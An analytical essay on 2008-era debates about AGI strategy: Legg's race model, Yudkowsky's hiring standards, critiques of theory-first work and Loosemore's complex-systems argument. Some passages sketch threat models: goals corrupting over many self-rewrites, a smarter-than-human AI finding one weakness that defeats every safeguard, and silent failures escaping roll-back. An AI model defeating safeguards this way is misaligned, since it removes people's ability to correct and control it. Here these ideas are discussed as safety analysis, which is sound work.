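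A commenter called Yvain pointed out that a team can do some theory and then start building. If its AGI is already more likely to be safe than a rival's, it should keep studying safety only while it is confident of still winning. In the model, this means continuing as long as $q(s-r)$ is rising. Suppose $q$ is 0.4 and $s-r$ is 0.1, which gives 0.04. Another year of theory raises $s-r$ to 0.15 and lowers $q$ to 0.3, which gives 0.045, so the year is worthwhile. If a second year raises $s-r$ only to 0.18 and lowers $q$ to 0.2, the result falls to 0.036, so the team should start building after the first year.

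Yudkowsky seemed to have no plans to stop, so Yvain inferred that he must have a very low opinion of his competitors. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He thought that anyone able to build an AGI would probably first become able to see why they shouldn't, as he had in 2002. Those who never saw it would waste a lot of time on vague methods. He said there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be, and still be that stupid". If so, $q$ is higher for a slow team than Legg supposed.

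Yudkowsky said he was generalising from one data point, and it is a weak one. A later commenter, William Quixote, objected that intelligent people can have different values, and that institutions put pressure on their members. He cited oil executives as capable people who seem willing to impose large risks on others. Even sympathetic insiders had doubts about $q$. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, one contributor was fairly confident that the Institute could assemble a competent team with abundant money, but less confident that it could attract a large share of the world's AGI talent without much better recruiting.

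### How safe a hurried AGI could be

Nobody in 2008 had a good way to estimate $s$ for a team in a hurry, and most of the disagreement depends on that number. Fox and Sotala put figures on it five years later. If the Institute had a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety, they would prefer a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety, since its expected safety is 0.16 rather than 0.10. They also thought that an intuitive "99%" means about 70%, so an expert who felt almost certain that a heuristic AGI would be deadly should still allow some chance that it would not be.

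Yudkowsky replied that a designer content with a 40% chance would never examine the problem closely enough to discover that the chance of doom was about 1. He gave one mechanism. Suppose that each time an AI rewrites itself, there is an independent probability $\varepsilon$ that its goals become corrupted. After $n$ rewrites, the chance that they are intact is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

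Yudkowsky imagined a billion rewrites, each with an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of failing to preserve the goals. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the goals survive with probability 0.37. If it is one in a hundred million, which would be superb reliability in most engineering, the probability falls to 0.00005. A 90% chance of survival requires $\varepsilon$ to be about one in ten billion. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a method that removed the independent risk altogether, and he thought one might exist because computer chips are so predictable.

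This argument is much better than the one about grading on a curve, because it explains why a design that looks 40% safe might be almost certain to fail. But it depends on the AI making a huge number of changes without anyone finding and reversing the bad ones. In 2011 Legg expected that the people who understood the first human-level AGI would scale it up well beyond human ability, and that it would be likely to improve itself only after that. At least while they were scaling it up, they could check each change.

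Fox and Sotala's readers also argued over whether several imperfect safeguards could add up to a good one. If an AI has a 50% chance of defeating each of two safeguards, and the chances are independent, it has a 25% chance of defeating both. One commenter replied that an AI more intelligent than people would find a single weakness that let it past every safeguard at once, so the second would add nothing. The answer depends on how much more capable the AI is than its designers, so a hurried team would have good reason to keep that difference small.

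Legg's own estimates were far less extreme than the illustrative ones. When Kruel asked him in 2011 about the consequences of a badly made AI, he said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. This suggests an $r$ much higher than 0.01, although the chance of extinction is not quite $1-r$, since surviving for a year is not the same as a good outcome. With $r$ at 0.5, a slow team with $q=0.05$ and $s=0.9$ gives a total of 0.52, while a fast team with $q=0.5$ needs an $s$ of only 0.6 to reach 0.55. Someone with Legg's estimates should usually favour the fast team, and someone with Yudkowsky's the slow one, even if they agree about who is likely to win.

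Yudkowsky and Nesov needed to show that $s$ was close to zero, because they were asking people to give up a large advantage in $q$. Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument that AGI without a proof of safety would probably be fatal. Legg had no strong evidence for a respectable $s$ either. He had shown that the theorists would probably lose, which was a reason to look for another strategy but not evidence that the other strategy would work.

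### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, but a fast team may change it. Impressive results attract money and competitors, and frightened competitors cut corners. Suppose rivals would otherwise have a chance $r=0.3$ of building a safe AGI. The overall chance of a safe AGI is then 0.35 with a fast team ($q=0.5$, $s=0.4$) and 0.33 with a slow one ($q=0.05$, $s=0.9$). If the fast team's success makes its rivals hurry and lowers $r$ to 0.2, its figure drops to 0.30, below the slow team's. Carl Shulman, another commenter, accepted the logic of cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless project, but warned that people tend to apply it in a biased way. A team could, for example, judge its rivals to be more reckless than they are.

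A slow strategy can also lower $r$, because if cautious people leave engineering for theory, those who keep building will be less cautious on average.

Cooperation could matter more than either team's speed. For the slow team in the table, somebody else builds the first AGI 95% of the time. Raising $r$ from 0.01 to 0.02 would add 0.0095 to the chance of a safe outcome, while making the team's own AGI perfectly safe would add only 0.005. So a theorist who accepted Legg's view of the race should spend a lot of time persuading the people likely to win it to take safety seriously. Nesov made a similar argument when he wrote that convincing the leading project to let a safety team work on its design would turn it into a Friendly AI project and take it out of the race. Legg had encountered researchers who thought the whole subject was nuts, which suggests that persuading them would have been difficult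 in 2008.

The theorists could also lose the race and still supply the winner with a theory. A commenter called Kingreaper suggested this a couple of years after the original exchange. If Yudkowsky finished his theory just as somebody else finished an AGI, the two might be combinable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a winning rival adopts the slow team's theory, and that its AGI is then safe half the time. The slow team's total becomes

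$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times (0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \approx 0.101,$$

nearly twice what it was. This is probably the best answer to Legg's claim that a group which comes second is unlikely to affect the future.

Yudkowsky's own reply to Legg counts against him. If doing the right thing is not a module, as he argued, nobody can simply attach a finished theory to someone else's AGI. He told Fox and Sotala that anyone who seriously tried to build plug-in safety would soon find it harder than building the surrounding AI. A rival would need the theory while it could still change its design, and the theorists would need to know enough about that design to produce something its builders could use. Legg's first objection, that people who work without a concrete design will miss important things, therefore applies even if the theorists never intend to win the race.

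The model also assumes that the first powerful AGI determines the outcome. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* argues that a second team would soon follow, and that a safe first AGI might not have time to set up worldwide surveillance and stop it. In a hard takeoff, the first AGI might gain so large a lead that the second team would not matter. In a slower takeoff, several AGIs would exist together, and the others could still be dangerous even if the first was safe.

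## Yudkowsky's standards for who should build AGI

Legg's argument for hurrying assumed that somebody else could build an AGI soon. Yudkowsky had met many of the likely candidates and was not impressed. He thought that building an AGI properly took extremely rare ability, and said so on a recruitment page from the early 2000s and, more bluntly, in a blog post of 28 September 2008.

### The recruitment page

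In a note attached to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might let a project succeed with fewer resources. The Institute therefore dropped open-source development in favour of a private research team. A small private team needs some way to choose people before they have contributed anything, whereas an open-source project can take contributions from anyone and throw away the bad ones.

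"So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" was Yudkowsky's guide for applicants. Jeff Kaufman quoted three passages from it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) and dated it to 2003, while a LessWrong commenter placed it around 2002. Other readers described parts of it from memory, and their descriptions are weaker evidence than Kaufman's quotations.

Yudkowsky set different standards of ability for two kinds of work. He thought any decent "True Hacker" could do the tasks that were separable from the deep problems of AI, so there might be a few places for people who were not geniuses. He expected fierce competition for these places and wanted programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output". He evidently wanted much more from the people working on the deep problems. One reader, commenting under Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), remembered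 reading several pages about how the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough.

Yudkowsky asked for little knowledge that a university could certify, though he thought some basic cognitive science might help. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but would not hold a candidate's "reckless youth" against them. He later told Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he saw no reason to disbelieve economists who consider college mostly a positional good, something people value because it puts them ahead of others.

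The passages Kaufman quotes on motives and conduct show Yudkowsky's attitude more than they list requirements. Yudkowsky wrote that much of the page was there to scare people away, and that most of it would be obvious to anyone with "a sharp sense of Singularity ethics". He added that the people he eventually hired would have needed only a hint. Besides reliability, he seems to have wanted people who already saw the stakes as he did.

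Together, requirements like these are very restrictive. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, a later essay on finding collaborators, points out that the share of people who have every quality on a list shrinks exponentially as the list grows. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is able enough, one in 10 of those has the right motives, one in 10 of those knows enough cognitive science, and half of those are reliable. Then one programmer in 200,000 qualifies, and a small non-profit known to a few thousand programmers will probably not find one. The essay's alternative is to take people who lack some of the skills and train them.

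The page also said that the team would probably work in Java, which amused later readers because the programmers had to be so good. Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a fast, well-tested language that could use many processors and was not C++. By then he no longer thought that AI was a coding problem, and by 2012 the Institute was looking for young people talented in maths and computer science who could invent new mathematics. Programming ability, the main thing he asked of most applicants in 2003, turned out to matter less than he had thought.

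A machine-learning researcher told Kaufman that the page was clearly the work of a crank, and Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody. When Kaufman asked Yudkowsky about the page, Yudkowsky skimmed it and treated it as a scientist might treat an old paper that the field has moved past but that doesn't need retracting.

### A creationist at lunch

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) told two stories about people he had met. He is the only source for both, and he named neither person. The first was about a pleasant man who was eager to start work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had trouble explaining to him that the man "didn't have a hope". The man answered that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding anyone to help him.

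The second ran a funded AGI project inside a major corporation. He had more experience than Yudkowsky, better credentials, plenty of computing power and probably at least three times the salary. He was the kind of person people had in mind when they told Yudkowsky that somebody else would build AI first, or asked whether there should be laws to stop him. They sat at the same table at one of the first AGI conferences, and when Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology, he learned that the man was a creationist who rejected evolution on biblical grounds.

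Yudkowsky concluded that there was no test a person had to pass before starting an AGI project. He was right, and this would have been true even if the man in his story had accepted evolution. The corporation that funded the man had presumably tested him for something, but nobody had tested whether he understood minds or the danger of building one. Hibbard's licensing scheme would have created such a test. Yudkowsky's story is quite a good argument for regulation, although he thought it was too early to discuss it.

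Yudkowsky used the creationist to correct his own habit of describing other researchers by how far they fell short of what an AGI researcher should be, as if they were all trying to be that person. Most of them had no such ideal. He drew a comparison to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who at twelve set out to write a BASIC program that would learn from experience and obey Asimov's laws. Aaronson wrote a good user interface but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. In Yudkowsky's explanation, he thought it would be cool to make an AI and didn't quite see why it was difficult.

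Aaronson replied in the comments that he had not really expected to succeed and that the day's work had taught him something. He asked whether AGI researchers might also be less foolish than they seemed, since people who build systems may succeed at something even if they miss their stated goal. Yudkowsky answered that you can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock. The reply is fair if the question is whether they will build an AGI. But Goertzel's case for building first rested on what researchers could learn from weak systems, so learning was a large part of his aim.

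### Who went into AGI

Yudkowsky rated the average person at an AGI conference above the average person at a mainstream AI conference, but well below the leading names in mainstream AI, such as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. He attributed this to selection. In the early days, people like McCarthy worked on general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was, and McCarthy eventually realised that he couldn't do it. Someone of Norvig's ability in 2008 knew what he could and couldn't do and made his career in mainstream AI, which left AGI to people who didn't see how hard it was.

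Field size alone can explain the pattern he described. Mainstream AI was a far larger field, and the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. If ability follows the same bell curve in both fields, the best of 10,000 mainstream researchers will be, on average, about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 AGI researchers about 2.5. Even if AGI researchers are half a standard deviation better on average, their best will be about 3.0 standard deviations above the mainstream mean.

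Some kind of selection probably did happen, but not necessarily for misunderstanding. Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI as an unfashionable subject with little money in it, which would also attract people who cared less than others about their careers. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, including Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher he did not think inferior to Norvig or McCarthy. The exceptions matter a lot if a few people decide who builds AGI first. Legg, for one, came from this community.

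Yudkowsky said the field's low standards had misled him too. When he was young, he compared himself with other people who planned to build AGI and became far too impressed with himself. He thought he should have compared himself with Norvig, or with E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability.

The essay makes three claims that need separate evidence: that building an AGI takes rare ability, that this ability shows in how a person talks or writes, and that Yudkowsky could recognize it.

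### Geniuses, assistants and the mob

James Miller, a commenter, doubted that AGI required rare people. He thought most innovation came from gradual improvement of existing products, so fifty people with the minimum intelligence for a master's in chemistry were worth more than one Yudkowsky. He expected AGI to emerge from small, continuous improvements to services like Google search, and he thought these improvements needed no precise theory of stable self-improvement.

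Carl Shulman replied that a fifty-fold difference in productivity would not be surprising among people inventing new algorithms. He added that four geniuses with 200 competent assistants might well beat six geniuses, but that this was different from replacing the whole group with 2,000 competent programmers. Miller answered that competent programmers contribute in both cases, so the chemist could help if he learned to program. As a test, he asked whether Google would pay Yudkowsky fifty times what it paid an average engineer. Others objected that engineers often accept much less than they are worth, and that Einstein's work had little commercial value in the short term.

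Yudkowsky conceded more to Miller's side than the essay suggests. When another commenter accused him of deciding that people couldn't contribute, he said he had claimed only that they couldn't have "cracked it". That is consistent with his recruitment page, which had places for people who were not geniuses, but hard to reconcile with his telling the chemist he had no hope of doing Friendly AI work.

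People on SL4 had argued about the same thing three years earlier. Michael Wilson expected the first AGI to be the work of "one mad genius", perhaps with a team carrying out instructions. He had tried designing an AGI with other people and found that they could not split the design into parts to work on separately. Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, replied that one person is too prone to conceptual mistakes and gets stuck. He pointed out that Google's founders had not designed the file system or the computing cluster their search engine depended on. This example is good evidence against a lone architect, but much weaker evidence that ordinary contributors could do the work, since the people who built those systems may also have been exceptional.

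Yudkowsky's own writing poses the most serious difficulty for the claim about rare ability. He wrote that ordinary AGI researchers were not dangerous as individuals, but that "the mob of them" was, because they could learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate hacks. Natural selection had produced human intelligence by keeping its lucky successes, and he rated an average engineer at least six levels above natural selection. He explained in the comments that one engineer might do in a year what evolution does in a million years, a factor of $10^6$.

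On that estimate, 100 engineers working for ten years do the equivalent of

$$100 \times 10 \times 10^6 = 10^9$$

years of evolution, which is longer than animals have existed. AI researchers had probably put in that much work by 2008 without producing an AGI. So either the estimate was far too generous or the work of different engineers does not add up so neatly. Yudkowsky had said only that a million years "sounds about right".

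Still, if a mob can build an AGI, then building one does not require rare ability, though building one that its makers understand and control may. Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he listed ways to wipe out humanity that were easier than making a Friendly AI. One was to tack together working methods without necessarily knowing why they work. Another was brute force, which he noted required less brilliance as computers got faster.

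The mob also weakens the reassurance he offered two days later, that anyone capable of building an AGI would probably first notice why they shouldn't. A community that succeeds by pooling hacks may have no member who understands enough to notice. One commenter thought such an AGI would be bad at improving itself, like a person performing brain surgery on themselves. If so, people might get some warning, but only as long as the system stayed bad at improving itself.

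### Judging ability from a conversation

Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently able reader could sense "a formidable mind" from Norvig's or McCarthy's website, but not from a typical AGI researcher's. The economist Robin Hanson objected that if Yudkowsky is impressed by people with big reputations, this may show only that he judges intelligence by the same cues as everyone else, since those cues could have won these people their reputations.

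Yudkowsky accepted that the objection had force, but he answered that some of the signs he judged people by could not be faked. Omohundro had once corrected Yudkowsky's mistake about Gödel's theorem, long after Yudkowsky thought he had finished with the subject. He had also met people who were socially awkward and good at mathematics, and he did not rate them low. This is a reasonable defence of his judgement of mathematical ability. It is a weaker defence of his judgement of who could build an AGI, because nobody had built one and so nobody could check which kinds of mathematical or scientific talent predicted success.

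Goertzel's main objection was that there were many kinds of intelligence, and Yudkowsky might be valuing the kind he was good at himself. Goertzel thought some other kind might matter more for a problem as poorly understood as AGI. He also had to choose whom to hire, and accepted that he would sometimes miss someone great. But he was more hesitant than Yudkowsky to treat his impressions as measurements of a person's general ability.

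Yudkowsky asked his critics what was supposed to be an easy question, whether a creationist could know enough to build a mind from scratch, reliably and without the luck that comes from many people trying. Goertzel strongly agreed that one could. He thought that understanding minds was a separate matter from beliefs about the origin of the universe, and that specific information about a person should outweigh any statistical link between creationism and low intelligence. Another commenter replied that creationism was related to understanding minds, since it involves a false belief about how natural intelligence arose.

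The best example for Goertzel's side was Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA and also denied that HIV causes AIDS. His case suggests that a person can make a major discovery in biochemistry while being badly wrong about a virus. But an AGI builder would also have to judge whether the machine was safe to switch on. Someone who reasons brilliantly about a design but ignores evidence against a cherished belief might be able to build an AGI and still be a poor judge of its dangers. The lunch conversation is therefore better evidence about the man's judgement than about his technical ability.

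Yudkowsky also made some allowance for strange beliefs. In the essay he listed openness to psychic powers as one sign that a researcher did not understand minds. A commenter then said that a reference to "weird psi experiments" in a talk had shaken his faith in Omohundro. Yudkowsky replied by citing the correction about Gödel's theorem, so he gave demonstrated skill more weight than an odd remark.

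### Checking the judge

Rejecting people is much easier than recognising the right ones. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has the necessary ability, and a judge classifies 95% of people correctly, whether or not they have it. Out of 100,000 applicants, 100 have the ability. The judge passes 95 of them, but also passes 4,995 people who lack it, so only about one in 54 of those who pass has the ability. More than 99.99% of his rejections are correct. Both of Yudkowsky's stories are about rejections, and a judge who rejected everybody would have got both right if the ability is as rare as Yudkowsky thought. The stories are therefore almost no evidence of whether he could identify a person who should build AGI, including himself.

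Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to distinguish the grades above your own. An outsider who couldn't tell an above-average scientist from Norvig would have to trust Yudkowsky's judgements without being able to check them. He exempted anyone concerned with AGI who "spoke fluent Bayesian", meaning someone comfortable reasoning in probabilities, but only someone who also spoke it could make that exemption.

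A commenter called Phil thought Yudkowsky was measuring the wrong thing. He suggested scoring people by

$$\text{intelligence} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{self-estimate of precision}},$$

on which he thought Yudkowsky did badly compared with other people interested in AGI. Someone with intelligence 10 who is half as precise as he believes scores 5, and someone with intelligence 8 who knows his own limits scores 8. The formula has an odd feature, which is that people can raise their score by underestimating themselves, but it captures a real worry. Another commenter was comforted that Yudkowsky would not run an AI without a formal proof that it was safe. Phil thought he was more likely to convince himself that he had a proof.

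Wei Dai, whose design for a cryptographic system had more than eighty citations without formal publication, suggested in the discussion under Salamon's call that Yudkowsky describe his work in enough detail for a reader to find a mistake. Dai had learned enough about Yudkowsky's new decision theory to get research ideas from it, but not enough to look for flaws. If the theory was wrong, anyone trying to reconstruct it would get stuck without knowing whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's. Dai also pointed out that most donors were not experts and had little to go on except status, so refusing to seek status made it harder for them to judge.

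Publishing would have tested Yudkowsky's own ability but not his judgement of other people. To test that judgement, he could have written down his ratings of the people he met at conferences and compared them ten years later with what those people had done. Other critics wanted him to show some code. When he faced a similar challenge under Salamon's call, he replied that he already knew he couldn't write a Friendly AI and didn't need "five years writing code" to humble him.

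### Applicants who stayed away

The clearest evidence that the standards discouraged applicants comes from the Institute. In December 2009 Salamon wrote that more than one brilliant, capable person had not contacted it because they weren't sure they were "good enough". She told doubtful readers to apply anyway and let the Institute decide, since losing a capable person would be much worse than reading an extra application.

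One reader said the seed AI page, or something very like it, gave off an air of "only the cool kids can play with us". Others said they had the impression that the Institute had a use only for donors and programmers. One of them had just applied after people told him he might be useful after all. Yudkowsky answered that the page described what it took to join the "Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not what it took to work for the Institute in any capacity. He agreed that it needed updating.

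Only a handful of people reported this, and nobody knows how many good programmers the page put off. The Institute was also short of money, which would have limited hiring anyway. But scaring people away may have been a bad method by Yudkowsky's own standards. If AGI attracts people who underestimate it, the most overconfident applicants are the least likely to be scared. The chemist was eager to start, while the people who stayed away doubted themselves, though some of them were apparently very able.

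By 2009 the Institute was recruiting much more widely. An earlier notice, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, had invited informal applications for projects such as forecasting AI progress and writing academic papers. That summer, fifteen LessWrong readers worked in a large house in Santa Clara. A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks there had worried that he wouldn't be nearly talented enough, but found that he could contribute. For the next round, Salamon offered room, board and, if needed, airfare, but no salary. The work included decision theory, popular writing and improving the LessWrong wiki.

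This brought more people into contact with the Institute but didn't settle how it would find people for the hardest work. Yudkowsky put finishing his book on rationality ahead of writing up his mathematics for publication. A commenter under Salamon's call thought good technical papers would do much more to attract the one-in-a-million people Yudkowsky wanted. He was writing two books on rationality in February 2011, according to notes of a conversation between GiveWell (2011) and the Institute.

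## The criticism that the theorists had built nothing

Yudkowsky thought that most people who wanted to build AGI did not understand it, and many of his critics answered that he had built nothing himself. They could mean that he had no working code, no formal results or no credentials, or that his way of working gave him no chance to be corrected by failure. In 2008 all four were largely true of him, so critics easily treated them as one criticism, though each needs a separate answer.

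### What the critics asked for

Yudkowsky meant to think until he understood the problem and then implement the solution. A commenter under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compared him to someone who wants to write the Great American Novel and decides to "pay quiet attention my whole life", work out what novel to write, and then write it. The commenter conceded that people very occasionally write novels this way, but thought the plan made even less sense for AGI. They put its chance of success at zero and wished for a futures market on it. Another reader of the same essay, who also had no program or theorem of Yudkowsky's to judge by, would have bet their future on him contributing something lasting and non-lethal.

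Another commenter asked for much less, considering "a formal definition of what 'Friendly' means" a reasonable minimum and not expecting AI code or even an implementation of Friendliness. Without a definition, the commenter suggested, Yudkowsky could offer a quantitative argument about the dangers of AI design, or about how giving power to an AI differs from giving it to people, or "a quantitative anything".

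The request for a formal definition is harder to meet than it sounds, because finding one would be a large part of solving the problem. Mathematicians used the idea of a continuous curve long before they had a satisfactory definition. The fallback requests were fairer. Yudkowsky made the quantitative claim that safe designs are a tiny fraction of possible designs, but had published no calculation to support it. He could also have proved a small result, for example that a certain kind of reward-maximising agent will deceive itself under stated assumptions. Other researchers later published similar results.

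The critic with the novel made the complaint about credentials without mentioning degrees. They told Yudkowsky that AI researchers were ignoring him because his method was misguided and vague, not because the researchers were "collectively, too dim" to have had his insights or because universities could not tolerate radical ideas. This is more reasonable than asking for a doctorate, since no university taught people to build AGI. But it assumes that the researchers had examined his work and rejected it. People who think a subject is nuts, as Legg found most AI researchers did, rarely read its literature closely enough to find the mistakes.

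The same critic ended by sarcastically congratulating Yudkowsky for holding a position that is "never put to the test". This seems the most serious of the four complaints, because it would apply even to a brilliant theorist with a chair at Princeton. A theorist whose theory is mostly unpublished and concerns a machine that does not exist can go on being wrong for decades, whereas a programmer with a wrong idea often finds out the same day, when the program crashes.

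### Bad novels and bad AIs

Yudkowsky responded to the demand for code by saying that he first had to find out which code to write. This is a complete answer if he was right that he lacked some essential piece of knowledge. But it makes the lack of formal results more awkward, because someone who does theory first should have formal results to show, just as a bridge engineer can show the calculations before pouring the concrete.

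Another commenter replied to the comparison with novels that the plan would sound a lot better if a bad novel could destroy the world. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each draft of a novel has a 5% chance of being great, and the writer has time for 20 drafts. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one is great is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Now suppose the writer spends all that time thinking and then writes a single draft with a 30% chance of being great. This is a bad choice for a novelist. But if the first bad draft kills everyone, thinking first raises the chance of success from 5% to 30%.

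The reply answers the complaint about code. It also answers part of the complaint about correction, because it explains why Yudkowsky could not learn by running AGIs and watching them fail. It does not address formal results or credentials, and it assumes that thinking raises the chance from 5% to 30%, which is what the critic doubted. One reader cited Harper Lee as proof that the plan can work. A later reader replied that, according to a *New York Times* article, Lee's editor had extensively rewritten her first draft and was largely responsible for the story. If so, even the standard example of a single great novel required a worse first draft and someone to correct it.

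Theorists can also show people drafts. A reader who finds a hole in a published proof does not endanger anybody, so the danger of a bad AGI does not excuse a theorist from publishing. In a late 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, about how to argue about AGI, Yudkowsky gave a reason for holding some things back. He said that if a theory about AGI capabilities is true, saying it aloud does the Earth a disservice, and if it is false, an argument that relies on it is unsound. This is a respectable reason for secrecy about how to make an AI more powerful, but a much weaker one for not writing down what "Friendly" means or why most designs are fatal.

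Yudkowsky could fairly say that he had already corrected himself once by reasoning alone. When a reader asked how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence, he replied that confidence and doubt were both easy to profess, and that people should look at what he was doing. He had raised the standard an AI idea must meet before he would rely on it. The change in his plans shows that reasoning can expose a bad design without anyone running it, as it later did for Hibbard. But Yudkowsky was judging his own designs, and the correction took him about five years.

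Two other readers looked for a middle course between running an AGI and never testing anything. One was reminded of accidents during the development of the atomic bomb, and wondered if the danger became real to those researchers only when one of them put one brick too many on the pile. Failures of that size kill the people nearby, but they are useful because others survive to change the procedures. The other reader suggested a roll-back system that would restore an earlier version of the AI whenever something went wrong. This would keep failures small if the operators noticed the problem while they could still trigger the roll-back, but it would not help with a silent failure, which they would notice too late.

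### Loosemore's argument from complex systems

Richard Loosemore made a general version of the complaint about correction. In September 2005, three years before the comment about novels, he argued on the SL4 mailing list that nobody could know what an AGI design would do before building all of it, however good their mathematics was.

In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) discussed systems made of many simple parts that compute a little, exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some lock into a fixed state soon after starting. A few show orderly behaviour on a large scale, and he called only these "Complex". He argued that mathematics could not derive their large-scale order from the rules their parts follow.

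Loosemore's example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Nothing in these rules is about movement, yet one pattern of five live cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Players have found many such patterns. Loosemore said that nobody would ever find a function that takes the rules as input and outputs all the patterns, because no such function exists.

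He then applied this to AI. Yudkowsky admired Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind assigns probabilities to its beliefs and updates them on evidence according to fixed rules. Loosemore thought AGI designers noticed that an intelligent system as a whole ought to reason like this, then assumed without justification that its smallest parts should too. A program built this way might run well on a few pieces of knowledge that its programmer had chosen, then gradually seize up as it learned more. He compared this to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit well in any small area but fail over a large one. The designer would discover the problem only by building a complete version that "grows up whilst interacting with a real environment".

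He also concluded that if working AGIs are Complex, an absolute guarantee of Friendliness is impossible and looking for one is a waste of time. He did not rule out other, weaker indications that an AI was Friendly.

Yudkowsky had asked for one example of a technical understanding from this field that had helped people predict something specific. He called the field chaos theory, which annoyed Loosemore, who considered chaos theory irrelevant to AI. Yudkowsky also denied mistaking Bayesian reasoning for a design, saying he used it to measure how well a mind works, much as engineers measure lift. He wrote that knowing how to measure lift isn't enough to build an aeroplane, but that it would be hard to build one without knowing how. He bet that he could describe how AIXI, given infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named.

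Loosemore replied that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same bet. They explained planetary motion with circles upon circles (epicycles), and with enough circles they could fit any observation while being wrong about what moved the planets. Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, and that an astronomer with only enough computing power for epicycles would still need to know that the planets really moved in ellipses. Loosemore would not name a subtlety, saying that he objected to the whole approach. He told Yudkowsky to demonstrate a real system that formed new abstract concepts from experience, instead of claiming that one would work.

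Both analogies have some force, but neither shows whether an AGI's behaviour can be predicted from its design. Loosemore's own example, Life, is more helpful. Life can simulate any computer, so no general method can answer every question about what its patterns will eventually do. It is still easy to prove that a glider alone on an empty grid will travel forever. Similarly, no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop, but programmers can still prove that particular programs do, usually because they wrote them to make the proof possible.

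In his reply that October, Michael Wilson, who sided with the Institute's approach, said he expected formally verifiable AGIs to look more like conventional software than like living things. A message in the thread *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* added that a system could be Complex in some respects and not in others, as plenty of technology already is. Its writer thought that rational components could combine into a rational whole and was working on a practical demonstration, so at least one person on that side accepted that the idea needed to be demonstrated.

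Loosemore had anticipated part of this. He granted that the Bayesian core of an AGI might be perfectly predictable, but he expected trouble in the parts that learn from the senses and connect the system's symbols to things in the world. This is the best part of his case, since a programmer can choose the learning rule but not everything the system will learn. The AI systems that later succeeded were large neural networks, and their developers discover much of what these networks can do by training and testing them. That is closer to Loosemore's picture than to Yudkowsky's, although it does not prove that nobody could have built a more predictable kind of AI.

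If Loosemore was right, though, his argument is also a problem for people who want to build first. If nobody can derive a large system's behaviour from its parts, it is hard to see how anyone could derive it from the behaviour of a smaller system, as a builder who learns safety from prototypes must do. Loosemore later made a related criticism of Goertzel's Novamente, arguing that subtle interactions between the components would come to dominate once such a system grew large enough. A prototype's good behaviour before that point is little evidence of what happens after it. Yudkowsky, who feared errors that stay hidden until the AI is powerful, could have used this to support his own side.

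Yudkowsky granted that people sometimes build technology without knowing what they are doing. But he wrote that because his concern was Friendly AI, he had given up "blind exploration" and would understand what he was doing before he did it. If both men were right, the sensible conclusion would be not to build an AGI of the Complex kind. Loosemore did not conclude this. He said he knew of other approaches that would work, but refused to discuss them until people understood his argument. He was therefore asking Yudkowsky for a working system while offering no design of his own, though he had less need of one because he was only arguing that a particular method would fail.

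### How the dispute ended

The quarrel that ended the dispute was about psychology. In the spring of 2006 Yudkowsky posted part of a book chapter on cognitive biases, including a well-known experiment about a woman called Linda. She is single, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. People tend to judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are active feminists, the probability that she is a bank teller is 5% and the probability that she is both is 4%.

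Loosemore (2006) objected to this account in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. He suggested that in ordinary conversation people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading the comparison is between 4% and 1%, and the usual answer is sensible. By August the argument had become bitter. Yudkowsky replied that psychologists had repeatedly tested and rejected this explanation, and told Loosemore to read the literature.

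Loosemore had also tried a related problem himself, in which people choose the most likely of three strings of the letters R and G. In his hurry, he compared the proportions of the letters, overlooked that the first string was shorter, and gave the standard wrong answer. He thought such quick judgements might belong to a powerful, adaptive way of thinking and should not count as mere stupidity. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers already studied biases as clues to the useful shortcuts that produce them, so the two men were closer on this than either acknowledged.

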